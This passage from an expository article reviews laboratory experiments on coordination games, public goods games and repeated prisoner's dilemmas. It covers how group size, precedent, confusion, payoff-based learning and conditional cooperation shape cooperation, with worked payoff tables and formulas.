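| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 | Minimum of 1 | Confidence needed in each other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% | 71% |
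| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% | 87% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% | 91 to 92% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% | 95% |

The pairs in the 1990 experiment also show that small group size is not enough to produce the efficient outcome. When partners stayed together, 90 per cent of the players reached 7 within seven rounds, and 12 of 14 pairs settled on the efficient outcome. When players changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend, although the payoffs were the same.

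A player in a fixed pair can lead by choosing 7 while the partner chooses 1. This costs the leader 60 cents in that round, but if the partner follows, the leader earns an extra 60 cents in every later round. A player who changes partners loses the same 60 cents, and the next partner has not seen the example. In a fixed group of sixteen, the others stay, but all fifteen must follow before the leader gains the full 60 cents a round.

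### How early rounds set a precedent

Players mostly respond to the last result. Weber describes this with a simple rule, adapted from Crawford's later work:

next choice = (1 − β) × own last choice + β × last minimum + error

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly players react, and they round the result to a whole number. The error represents their uncertainty about one another and shrinks as they gain experience. Without errors, a player above the minimum moves down toward it, and a player at the minimum stays there. For example, if β is one half and two players have just chosen 7 and 5, they next choose 6 and 5.

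Errors can then push the minimum lower, especially in large groups, because a single low choice is enough. If errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of two errors is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of fifteen is 1.74 below. A large group can therefore drift down to the lowest choice even if no member intends it.

The direction of play changes when one low choice no longer matters. In the same team's 1991 companion experiment, payoffs depended on the median number in groups of nine, and players lost money for being far from it. With a few minor exceptions, every group settled within five or ten rounds on the equilibrium that matched its first median. Members of a group with a first median of 4 would end up earning $1 each per round, although they could have earned $1.30 if all had chosen 7. The first round set a precedent, which held because nobody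 could gain by departing from it alone. *The Saga of KPR* (Sharma, Anamika and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar "continental divide" game, in which groups stayed near whichever of two equilibria they started near, even if it was the worse one.

Such persistence is not always due to history. The economist Omar Al-Ubaydli points out that a group may keep making the safe choice because its members are risk-averse, whatever happened in the first round. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this by paying some subjects with lottery tickets, with each point worth a one per cent chance of winning $35. Under this scheme, people get the best chance of the prize by maximising their expected points, however much they dislike risk. By the last round, these subjects' choices did not differ significantly from those of subjects paid in cash in any of the sixteen games. Risk aversion is therefore unlikely to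 explain the two-player results, though lasting pessimism about other people could have much the same effect.

### Groups that reached the efficient equilibrium

Changing the game every round can encourage efficient play. *Strategic similarity and emergent conventions* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin, 2000) reports an experiment in which subjects played a series of stag hunts with varying payoffs and labels. Subjects could not just repeat the action that had worked last time, so they had to find a principle that applied to all the games. When a group settled on a principle, that principle was to play for the efficient equilibrium.

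Cooper and Van Huyck (2017), in *Coordination and Transfer*, repeated this with twelve groups of eight, who played in changing pairs for 75 rounds. Apart from a small constant added to every payoff, two players who chose the efficient action earned 370 points each, and a player who chose it alone earned nothing. The safe action paid the same amount whatever the other player chose, and the experimenters drew that amount at random between 1 and 369 for each round. By the last fifteen rounds, eight groups were choosing the efficient action at least 80 per cent of the time, and no group had settled on anything else. Four of those eight chose it in practically every round, even when the safe action was risk-dominant.

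But the change was small. Subjects chose the efficient action about 85 per cent of the time in the first fifteen rounds and 88 per cent in the last fifteen. Nine groups became more efficient and three became less so. Most of these groups improved on an efficient start and did not have to move away from an inefficient equilibrium.

Weber tried to give large groups a good start too. He brought twelve students together but let only two of them play at first. After giving the pair five or six rounds to reach an efficient outcome, he slowly added the others, usually one at a time and on a schedule that everyone knew. In nine groups, the newcomers had seen the minimum in every earlier round. Three of these groups reached full size with a minimum of 7, three with a minimum of 3, 4 or 5, and three with a minimum of 1. All five groups that started with twelve players fell to a minimum of 1.

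Growing slowly did not help if the newcomers knew nothing of the group's past. In three sessions the newcomers waited in another room until they joined, and every group had fallen to a minimum of 1 by the time it had eight members. Knowing the group's past seems to matter because it lets everyone expect the same thing. The evidence is suggestive but not strong when each session counts as one observation. In one-tailed tests comparing the slowly grown groups that had informed newcomers with the other groups, the p-value is about 0.09 for groups that started large and 0.06 for groups with uninformed newcomers. Still, earlier experiments with this game had never produced a group of that size at 7.

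People do not necessarily see the need to grow a group slowly. In a further experiment, Weber let four subjects act as managers and decide how quickly to expand their groups. All four expanded too fast, and the minimum dropped. Two of them started again more slowly and brought groups of twelve to minimums of 6 and 7. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), the players themselves could leave a group or merge with another, and larger groups could earn more. In most communities, small groups that had established a norm of maximum effort grew into large, efficient ones.

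Groups can also recover from a bad start if some members are willing to pay more to bring about the change. In *Cost-sharing in Directed Networks*, Liu, Mak and Rapoport had groups of ten choose how to travel in each of 50 rounds. A private car cost $20. A shuttle cost $150, split equally among everyone who took it, and a carpool cost each rider $10 plus an equal share of $70. If all ten made the same choice, each paid $20 by car, $17 by carpool or $15 by shuttle, and all three outcomes were equilibria. Switching from the car to the shuttle saved money only if at least eight people did it, and someone who switched alone would pay $150.

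Half of the groups settled on the shuttle and half on their cars. (Liu and colleagues report results for ten groups, but the fifty subjects they describe in this condition would fill only five groups of ten.) In the first ten rounds, cars made up 45 per cent of choices in the groups that later settled on the shuttle and 46 per cent in the others. The groups that later settled on cars took the shuttle more often at first, 32 per cent of the time against 24 per cent in the shuttle groups. By the last ten rounds, cars made up 2 per cent of choices in the shuttle groups and 96 per cent in the others. Unlike in the median game, the first round did not predict which option a group would settle on.

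Liu and colleagues attribute the move to the shuttle partly to "strategic teaching", in which a player accepts losses now to draw the others toward a better outcome. In one group, a player took the shuttle in all 50 rounds, and by round 31 nine of the ten members had settled on it. Liu and colleagues also think the carpool helped as an intermediate step, because switching to it alone cost a player $80, compared with $150 for the shuttle. This is plausible, but every group had the carpool option, so the experiment cannot show how much it contributed.

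In a second condition, each player's car cost a different amount between $16 and $24, which only that player knew. The shuttle was still cheapest for everyone if all ten took it, yet no group converged on it, and nine of ten ended up in their cars. Someone whose car cost $16 would save money only if all nine others took the shuttle, and nobody knew how many such people there were. This condition changed both the costs and what players knew about them, so either change could explain the failure.

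### How far a good precedent carries

David Cooper and John Van Huyck tested whether groups that had learned to play stag hunts efficiently would also do well in the minimum-effort game. Two groups of eight learned the efficient convention in the stag hunts, but their choices fell rapidly toward the lowest number in the new game. Cooper and Van Huyck later explained that a player who is 80 per cent sure that each other person will make the efficient choice has an 80 per cent chance of success with one partner, but only a 21 per cent chance with seven. In a less demanding test, where payoffs did not always depend on the lowest number, experience with the stag hunts did lead players to choose higher numbers.

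A new game that rewards players for defecting is a harder test of a precedent. In *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, Duffy and Fehr (2014) had 140 students play in groups of ten, with random partners in each round and a five-in-six chance of another round. Two cooperators earned 20 cents each, two defectors earned 10 cents each, and a lone cooperator earned nothing. A lone defector earned 10 or 15 cents in the stag hunt and 25 or 30 cents in the prisoner's dilemma. Only the lone defector's payoff differed between the games, and because play could continue, full cooperation was a possible equilibrium in both.

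Duffy and Fehr's groups often learned to cooperate in the stag hunt, but this cooperation never carried over to the prisoner's dilemma. Raising a lone defector's pay from 15 to 25 cents was enough to undo it. Colin Camerer and Marc Knez had earlier found that efficient play in a minimum-effort game did increase cooperation in a later prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds.

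## Public goods games: why contributions usually fall

In the minimum-effort game, a group could stay at the best outcome because nobody gained by leaving it, but in a public goods game each player gains by contributing less. Players usually begin about halfway between the Nash equilibrium and the joint optimum and then drift toward the equilibrium, the reverse of what the Japanese students seemed to do. Researchers have known this since the 1980s but still disagree about the cause. Some think most players are willing to cooperate but gradually give up on one another. Others think most players are selfish and need some practice to notice that contributing loses them money.

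### The standard game

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used what has become the standard version. Four players receive 20 tokens each and simultaneously decide how many to give to a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including the giver:

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions of all four

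If each player gives either everything or nothing, the payoffs are as follows.

| Players who give all 20 tokens | Each giver earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 80 |
| One | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Two | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| Three | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Four | 32 | – | 128 |

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, losing 0.6 whatever the others do. The group gains 0.6, because the four players each receive 0.4, for a total of 1.6. In a single round, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing and earn 20. At the joint optimum, everyone contributes everything and earns 32, but a player who kept all 20 tokens while the others contributed theirs would earn 44. If the players know which round is the last, backward induction shows that the equilibrium is to contribute nothing in every round.

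Economists call the game linear because each extra token has the same effect no matter how many the project already holds. The share of tokens given therefore equals the efficiency score, which makes progress easy to measure. A group whose members each give 5 of their 20 tokens earns 23 per member, a quarter of the way from 20 to 32.

### Ten rounds and a restart

Fischbacher and Gächter had 140 students in Zurich play ten rounds, with a computer reshuffling the groups after each one. The students contributed 8 tokens on average in the first round and about 0.64 fewer in each round after that. Contributions fell in all six sessions, and a linear fit ends at about 2 tokens in round ten.

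In *Why Free Ride?*, Andreoni (1988) set out to explain the already familiar fall in contributions. His groups had five members with 50 tokens each. A token was worth one cent to a player who kept it, or half a cent to every member if the player contributed it. Thirty subjects, the "Partners", stayed in the same group throughout, while forty "Strangers" changed groups after every round.

| | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 7 | Round 10 |
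|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners: average tokens given | 24.1 | 18.8 | 12.8 | 5.8 |
| Strangers: average tokens given | 25.4 | 22.2 | 17.8 | 12.2 |
| Partners who gave nothing | 17% | 23% | 40% | 70% |
| Strangers who gave nothing | 15% | 15% | 23% | 43% |

Andreoni tested whether the early giving was a selfish strategy. A player who fully understands the game may still give at first, to keep the others giving, and stop shortly before the end. Only Partners could profit from this, so they should have given more than Strangers, but they gave less in every round.

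The result of that comparison has not replicated consistently. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson, 2008) collected thirteen comparisons of the two arrangements. Partners gave more in five, Strangers gave more in four, and four showed no difference.

Andreoni's other test has held up better. In the second of his two runs, he surprised the subjects after round ten by telling them they would play another ten rounds, though he stopped them after three for lack of money. The 15 Partners' average contribution immediately returned to within 0.2 tokens of its first-round level, and six of them gave exactly what they had given in round one. The Strangers' average rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, but was down to 5.3 two rounds later. Croson (1996), in *Partners and strangers revisited*, repeated the experiment with groups of four. Unlike Andreoni's, her Partners gave more than her Strangers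 during the first ten rounds, but she also found that the restart had a larger effect on Partners.

Learning does not easily explain this restart effect, because players who have learned that giving loses money should not forget it when an experimenter announces more rounds. Andreoni concluded that most subjects understood the incentives from the start. But a selfish player in a fixed group also has a reason to give again after a restart, because several rounds remain in which to encourage the others to give. Later experiments suggest a mixture of causes. Giving no longer rebounds when players cannot see one another's contributions, which is consistent with selfish players giving to encourage others. But it still rebounds among people who know that their partners are computer programs, which is hard to explain unless some players are confused.

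### Giving a little less than others

A conditional cooperator is someone who contributes more when others contribute more. If such people want to match the others but give slightly less, contributions will decline even in a group with no selfish members. Fischbacher and Gächter tested this by separately measuring how much people wanted to contribute and how much they expected others to contribute.

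To measure what people wanted, the experimenters had each subject fill in a table with 21 rows, one for each average amount the other three might give, from 0 to 20. In each row, the subject wrote how much they would give. A random draw picked one member of each group, whose table set their contribution. The other three made ordinary contributions, and their average determined which row applied. Since any row could cost real money, a selfish subject had a reason to write zero in all of them. The subjects knew they would fill in the table only once, so they could not use it to influence later play.

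Fifty-five per cent of the subjects were conditional cooperators. Twenty-three per cent wrote zero in every row. Another 12 per cent gave more as others gave more, but only up to a point, after which they gave less. The remaining 10 per cent followed no recognisable pattern. On average, the tables came close to this line:

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × average contribution of the others

A typical subject who expected the others to give 10 tokens would therefore give about 5.

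In the ten ordinary rounds, Fischbacher and Gächter also asked the subjects to guess what the others would give, and paid a small bonus for accuracy. People revised their guesses only part of the way toward what they had just seen:

new expectation = 0.569 × old expectation + 0.415 × what the others just gave + 0.118

The two weights add up to almost 1, so expectations fall only if contributions do. People did not simply become gloomier with time.

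A hand calculation shows how these habits lower contributions. Suppose four players each start by giving 8 tokens and expect the others to repeat their last contributions. If they matched those contributions exactly, they would keep giving 8. If they instead follow the average table, each gives 0.956 + 0.425 × 8 = 4.4 tokens in round two and 0.956 + 0.425 × 4.4 = 2.8 in round three. Contributions eventually level off at about 1.7.

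Real players' contributions fell more slowly because their expectations lagged behind what others actually gave, and because they gave more than their tables implied. Their contributions were close to 0.242 times the table entry, plus 0.666 times the expectation, minus 0.473. For example, if everyone starts by giving 8 and expecting 10, the expectation falls to 9.1 in round two. The average table entry for that expectation is 4.8, but each player gives 6.8.

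| Round | Tokens given, following the table exactly | Expectation, with real players' habits | Tokens given, with real players' habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

This imaginary group has no free riders, but giving still falls because each member gives a little less than they expect from the others. Each then sees the others give less than expected, expects less next time and gives less again. Fischbacher and Gächter ran a fuller simulation using every subject's own table, and its results closely matched the real averages. When they gave all the simulated players the same average table, giving fell at much the same speed but stopped falling near the end. They concluded that free riders speed up the decline but aren't necessary for it.

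The close fit is limited evidence, because the simulation's weights came from the same ten rounds that it reproduced. The table entry would have had a weight of 1 if the tables had predicted behaviour perfectly, but its weight was 0.242, and only 0.443 after leaving out the subjects with no recognisable pattern. The tables therefore partly predict how people play, but much less well than they would if each person followed a fixed rule.

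A more basic objection is that a subject who wrongly believes that the most profitable contribution depends on what the others give would fill in the table just as a conditional cooperator would.

### Learning what pays

Andreoni himself found a good deal of confusion among players in a 1995 experiment, which Andreoni and Croson describe. He paid some subjects according to how their earnings ranked against other people's. Giving tokens away can only lower a player's rank, so he attributed any giving by these subjects to confusion. Confusion accounted for at least a third of the giving in the ordinary game, and kindness for at least 43 per cent. Many subjects seemed to understand that keeping their tokens paid best, but went on giving for some time to try to get the others to cooperate. They stopped when that failed.

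Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West, two evolutionary biologists, think that confusion matters far more than this. Their main tool is an experiment in which subjects play a public goods game without knowing that other people are involved, so they cannot be contributing out of kindness. Subjects decide how many virtual coins to put into a "black box", which returns an uncertain number (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022, *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*). They can improve their earnings only by trying different amounts and seeing what happens, which is called payoff-based learning. In the original experiments, subjects began by putting in 40 to 50 per cent of their coins and were down to about 15 per cent by round 16. Players who knew they were in a public goods game did much the same.

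How quickly people can learn this way depends on how much of their payoff they control. In the standard game, a player's own choice can change that player's payoff by 12 tokens (20 × 0.6), while the other three players' choices can change it by 24 (60 × 0.4). The player therefore controls a third of the possible variation. For a group of N players and a return of m per token, the general formula is:

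influence = (1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(N − 1)]

When a player's own contribution has little effect on their earnings, other people's contributions make the cost of giving hard to notice. A player may give more, earn more because others happened to be generous, and wrongly conclude that giving more raised their earnings.

Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, tested this with 216 people in Oxford. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, where influence is 43 per cent, the share of their coins that subjects put into the black box fell from 46 to 15 per cent over 16 rounds. With twelve players, or with a return of 0.8, influence is only 11 or 12 per cent, and subjects were still putting in about half of their coins at the end. When asked afterwards what the experiment was about, at most five of the 216 mentioned anything social,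 and most thought it was about risk, gambling or investment.

They then analysed 237 published games with 17,940 players. On average, players gave 49 per cent of their tokens in the first round, and giving fell by 2.4 percentage points in each later round. As the learning account predicts, it fell faster where players had more influence over their own payoffs. That influence made less difference in games that showed players what the others in their group earned, because they could see that those who gave less earned more.

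A separate set of ten games had a return above 1, so giving earned the most for both the giver and the group. Both selfish and kind players should therefore have given everything from the start. Contributions began at 66 per cent and rose slowly.

Those ten games are strong evidence that some players do not understand what they are doing. The comparison of the 237 games is weaker evidence that learning causes the decline, because a kind player might also keep giving for longer when a high return means that giving loses them less and helps others more. Burton-Chellew and West tried several statistical models based on fairness or on the benefits of giving, and none fitted as well as influence. But they had only the average contributions from each study, so they could not see how individual players responded to one another.

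The speed of the fall is also hard to explain by trial and error alone. In the easiest black box, where players had 43 per cent influence, contributions fell by about 2 percentage points per round. They fell by about 3 points per round among Fischbacher and Gächter's subjects, who had 33 per cent influence, and among Andreoni's Strangers, who had only 20 per cent. Players who know the rules therefore cut their giving faster than players who can only experiment. They may be reasoning about the incentives or reacting to one another. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012), in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, also compared the standard game with one in which players had little information. They found that simple learning could not produce the usual pattern of contributions, and concluded that the decline is not due purely to confusion.

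Burton-Chellew and West have since shown that people do learn in the harder black boxes if they have more rounds. They replaced the hidden human partners with computer programs that chose at random, and let some subjects play for 40 rounds. Subjects were contributing 9 or 10 of their 20 coins after 16 rounds, and 5 or 6 after 40. This supports the idea that payoff-based learning occurs, but too slowly to explain what happens in ten rounds of a game with low influence.

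### Showing players their payoffs

In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) tried to separate the two explanations in the standard game. They had 616 people in Lausanne play nine rounds in fixed groups of four. The only difference between conditions was whether players saw their partners' contributions, their own earnings, both or neither after each round.

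Players who saw only their earnings reduced their giving from 49 to 18 per cent, while those who saw only their partners' contributions reduced theirs from 47 to 29 per cent. Showing players their earnings as well as the contributions made giving fall 1.5 percentage points per round faster than showing contributions alone. This comparison is the most telling because anyone who understands the rules can calculate their earnings from the contributions, so displaying them adds no new information.

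This would be hard to explain if everyone understood the game. Conditional cooperation might still play a part if seeing a disappointing payoff makes players more annoyed with the others, but Burton-Chellew and Guérin have further evidence of confusion. Before the main game, each subject played one round with computer programs that chose at random. All the subjects knew that giving could help nobody, but 82 per cent gave something. After the main game, only a quarter correctly answered that the most profitable contribution in a single round does not depend on what the others give. When asked about their motives, 54 per cent said they had been trying to make as much money as possible for themselves, and 28 per cent said they had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes.

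Burton-Chellew and Guérin overstate their evidence, though, when they call the effect of seeing partners' contributions negligible. Giving fell by 0.9 points more per round among players who saw contributions than among players who saw nothing. Because only 21 groups played without information, the margin of error is wide, from a decline roughly 2.2 points per round faster to one 0.5 points slower. The true effect could be as large as the effect of seeing payoffs. The experiment shows that learning from payoffs contributes to the decline, but disappointment with others could also contribute substantially.

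### Conditional cooperators who stop being conditional

Fischbacher and Gächter's explanation requires that people keep the same willingness to reciprocate while their expectations fall. They could check this because subjects in half of the sessions filled in the tables before the ten rounds and the others did so afterwards. The results were very similar. Eighteen of the subjects who had already played wrote zero throughout, compared with 14 of those who had not.

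Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, ran a more demanding test by asking the same people in every round how they would respond to each possible transfer from a partner. The 134 students in Trento played a two-person game with a new partner in each of ten rounds. Each player could send 0, 50 or 100 tokens to the other, who received three times as much. Players wrote down their responses before learning whether they would move first or second.

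About two-thirds of the players began as conditional cooperators. Of the 54 who began by matching their partner exactly, only 16 were still mostly doing so in the last five rounds. Of the 35 who began by sending nothing regardless of what their partner sent, 27 still did. Many conditional cooperators became unconditional defectors, and almost nobody did the reverse.

Andreozzi and colleagues concluded that changing expectations explained only part of this change. The odds that a player would choose a conditionally cooperative strategy fell by about 21 per cent per round without controlling for expectations, and by about 16 per cent after controlling for them.

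Some players may have learned that they could earn more by keeping what they received. Others may have stopped reciprocating because they were disgusted to meet people who never would. To compare these explanations, Andreozzi and colleagues told some first movers their partner's whole strategy, including how the partner would have answered a generous transfer. This made no difference, so they lean toward the learning explanation. The result does not transfer directly to the standard game, in which four players choose simultaneously, and filling in the same schedule ten times may have made people think harder about it. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a schedule filled in once reveals a lasting preference.

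### The dispute since 2024

In 2024, Wang and colleagues argued that better instructions nearly eliminate confusion. Their subjects had to answer every question in a quiz correctly before they could start playing. Afterwards, when asked what contribution would earn them the most if the others gave 30 tokens in total, only 2.5 per cent in one study and 4 per cent in another answered incorrectly.

Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74 per cent of the subjects in the second study wrongly answered another question, which asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others give. It does not, and a person who understands the game should get both questions right. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some subjects may think their own choice can influence the others within the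 same round. They also cite an earlier study of 2,042 people, about 40 per cent of whom wrongly answered a question like the one Wang's team preferred. The mix of conditional cooperators, free riders and other types in that study depended considerably on whether people had understood the game.

Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, added that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with a shorter quiz, so they could not show that the long quiz had reduced confusion. Wang and colleagues' subjects also gave substantial amounts to computer partners. This is weaker evidence of confusion than it seems because, as Burton-Chellew and West acknowledge, people may feel inclined to help even a computer.

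Explaining the incentives more clearly does not seem to change how people play, either. Another recent experiment told some players explicitly which choice would earn them the most and which would earn the group the most. This had no significant effect on their contribution tables or on their contributions over repeated rounds. Either the players were not giving out of confusion, or a plain statement is not enough to clear it up.

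A large field study offers a different explanation, that people understand the situation but get tired of cooperating. In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. The members of each group, usually five, repaid a loan together in monthly instalments, and all of them lost access to future credit if the group did not repay in full. Among groups that went on to another loan, the share of each instalment paid within 30 days fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points per month. It jumped by 4.24 points when a new loan began, but then fell faster than it had during the previous loan.

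These borrowers had known the terms for years and largely kept the same partners, so they had little left to learn. In interviews, they described members who had become "relaxed" or "tired of paying". But unlike contributing in a public goods game, repaying in full can be an equilibrium, because a member whose payment decides whether the group gets another loan has a selfish reason to pay. A new loan also comes with money and a reminder from the lender's staff about the members' duties, whereas Andreoni's restart was only an announcement. The study shows that fading motivation can produce a decline and a rebound, but not that it does so within an hour in a laboratory.

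### How far contributions fall

No single explanation accounts for all of this evidence. The effect of displaying payoffs is hard to explain without learning, but learning alone does not easily explain why Andreoni's Partners returned to their first-round giving. Learning and matching also reinforce each other, since a player who stops giving for selfish reasons disappoints those who were trying to match others' contributions.

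Both sides agree that contributions drift toward the Nash equilibrium but seldom reach it. In Andreoni's tenth round, only two of the six Partner groups gave nothing. Nine of the 30 Partners still gave an average of 19.4 tokens each, and five of those nine had given nothing in some earlier round, so they evidently knew that they could. This remaining giving does not by itself prove kindness, because about 4 per cent of the people in the original black box experiments also put in all their coins in the last round, roughly the same share as in the ordinary game.

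The two sides also agree that good intentions will not stop the decline in contributions. Burton-Chellew and West recommend giving people a personal reason to cooperate. Fischbacher and Gächter think most people are already willing to cooperate, but conclude that groups need something more, such as a chance to talk or to punish free riders.

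## Prisoner's dilemmas with no known last round

When another round is always possible, a selfish player has a reason to cooperate, because the partner can reward or punish the player's current choice later. With practice, nearly everyone learns to cooperate in some prisoner's dilemmas with random endings and to defect in others, depending largely on the payoffs and the chance of another round.

A repeated game with continuation probability δ lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or two rounds at δ = 1/2, four at 3/4 and ten at 0.9. Subjects understand this reasonably well. Dal Bó and Fréchette report in their survey that when an experimenter asked subjects how long a game would last on average, 71 per cent answered exactly right for δ = 1/2 and 56 per cent for δ = 3/4. The average guesses were 1.96 and 3.81 rounds.

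### Measuring temptation and risk

Experiments use different payoffs, so researchers rescale them for comparison. They subtract the payoff for mutual defection from every entry in the table, then divide each result by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −ℓ |
| **Defect** | 1 + g | 0 |

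Here g is the gain from defecting on a cooperator and ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a defector, each divided by how much more mutual cooperation pays than mutual defection. In the 7-5-3-1 game, all three amounts are $2, so g and ℓ are both 1.

The earlier comparison of Grim with defecting at once works for any such payoffs. If the partner plays Grim, a player who does the same earns an expected 1/(1 − δ), and one who always defects earns 1 + g. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium if

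1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which is the same as δ ≥ g/(1 + g)

The loss ℓ does not appear in this condition, because it assumes that the partner will cooperate. A real player cannot be sure of that. If the partner always defects, a Grim player loses ℓ in the first round and earns nothing afterwards. For a player who thinks the partner will play Grim with probability p and Always Defect otherwise, the expected totals are:

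Grim: p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ

Always Defect: p(1 + g)

At p = 1/2, Grim earns at least as much when δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ), and cooperation is then risk-dominant. The basin of Always Defect is the value of p at which the two totals are equal:

basin = (1 − δ)ℓ / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)]

If δ is below g/(1 + g), Grim earns less than always defecting, even against another Grim player, and researchers set the basin at 1. In the 7-5-3-1 game, cooperation is risk-dominant when δ is at least 2/3. At δ = 3/4 the basin is 1/3, so Grim is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is more than 1/3 likely to play it too.

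The formula gives the same answer for tit-for-tat, the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last choice. Tit-for-tat also loses ℓ once against a partner who always defects, and it defects from then on.

### Six versions of one game

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested how much these conditions matter by having 266 New York University students play for about fifty minutes. Players earned 25 points each for mutual defection and 32, 40 or 48 each for mutual cooperation. A lone defector earned 50 and a lone cooperator 12. The probability of another round, δ, was 1/2 or 3/4. Each session used one of the six combinations of cooperation payoff and δ. A point was worth 0.6 cents.

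At δ = 3/4, with a reward of 32 points for mutual cooperation, g is 2.57 and ℓ is 1.86. A repeated game lasts four rounds on average, so a Grim player who meets another earns an expected 4 × 32 = 128 points. Always Defect earns 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 against Grim. If the partner always defects, Grim earns 12 + 3 × 25 = 87 points and Always Defect earns 4 × 25 = 100. Choosing Grim over Always Defect therefore gains 3 points if the partner plays Grim and loses 13 if the partner always defects. Grim does at least as well on average only if the player is at least 13/16, or 81 per cent, confident that the partner plays Grim.

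Raising the reward to 48 points lowers g to 0.09 and ℓ to 0.57. Two Grim players now earn an expected 192 points each, 67 more than a player who always defects against Grim. The possible loss is still 13 points, so the basin falls to 13/80, or 0.16. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in both versions, but it is risk-dominant only when the reward is 48.

With a reward of 32, the share of students who cooperated in the first round of a repeated game was 34 per cent in their first game and averaged 26 per cent over the whole session. With a reward of 48, the share started at 57 per cent, averaged 85 per cent, and reached high levels in all three sessions.

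| δ | Reward for mutual cooperation | Basin of Always Defect | First-round cooperation, first repeated game | First-round cooperation, all repeated games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 1 | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

In the first repeated game, students were no more likely to cooperate when δ was 3/4 than when it was 1/2. Over the whole session, the higher δ more than doubled cooperation at every reward.

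The basin helps explain why practice has this effect. Suppose everyone who cooperates in the first round is playing Grim or tit-for-tat. In the version with a basin of 0.81, where 34 per cent began by cooperating, a Grim player would earn, on average, about 8 points less per repeated game than someone who always defected. Anyone who noticed this and switched to defecting made cooperation even less profitable for the remaining cooperators. In the version with a basin of 0.16, a Grim player would earn, on average, about 32 points more than someone who always defected, and each new cooperator increased that advantage.

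On this account, cooperation should rise if it starts above the basin and fall if it starts below. Five of the six versions fit. The exception is the version with δ = 1/2 and a reward of 48, where 57 per cent began by cooperating, well above the basin of 0.38, but cooperation then fell. This may be because half of those repeated games ended after a single round, in which defecting always earned more. Students who had just played several short games may have concluded that cooperating earned less.

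The same version shows why the basin is a better guide to cooperation than the equilibrium condition alone. Its δ is 0.42 above the minimum for cooperation to be an equilibrium, compared with 0.35 for the version with δ = 3/4 and a reward of 40. Yet students cooperated 39 per cent of the time in this version and 61 per cent in the other, as this version's larger basin would suggest.

Because students changed partners within a session, each session is one independent group, and each version of the game had only three sessions. In six of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk-dominant, students cooperated more in the last repeated game than in the first, and in the other three they cooperated less.

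### Fifteen experiments together

For their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects under 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. The table shows first-round cooperation.

| | First repeated game | Seventh | Fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
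| Cooperation is not risk-dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

By the seventh repeated game, the gap in cooperation rates between games where cooperation could be an equilibrium and games where it could not had grown from 17 to 35 percentage points. Almost all of this growth came from people learning to defect where cooperation could not be an equilibrium. About six in seven of the subjects in those games played single rounds with changing partners, so the comparison is mostly between repeated play with the same partner and single rounds. The figures for the fifteenth game cover only 1,030 subjects because many sessions were shorter.

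Cooperation varied widely around the average of 49 per cent. In the seventh repeated game, it ranged from 0 to 87 per cent across the games in which it could be an equilibrium. It was very low in a game with g = 1, ℓ = 8 and δ = 3/4. That δ is well above the 1/2 needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium, but a lone cooperator loses so much that the basin is 0.80. In a game with g and ℓ both 1/3 and δ = 7/8, the basin is 0.05, and 86 per cent cooperated.

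Even when cooperation is risk dominant, most people may not cooperate. For example, with g = 1/2, ℓ = 3.5 and δ = 7/8, the basin is 0.35, but only about a third cooperated. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when conditions strongly favour it. Two-thirds of the choices they analysed came from papers that one or both of them co-wrote, but they found that the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

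### Why the early experiments found so little

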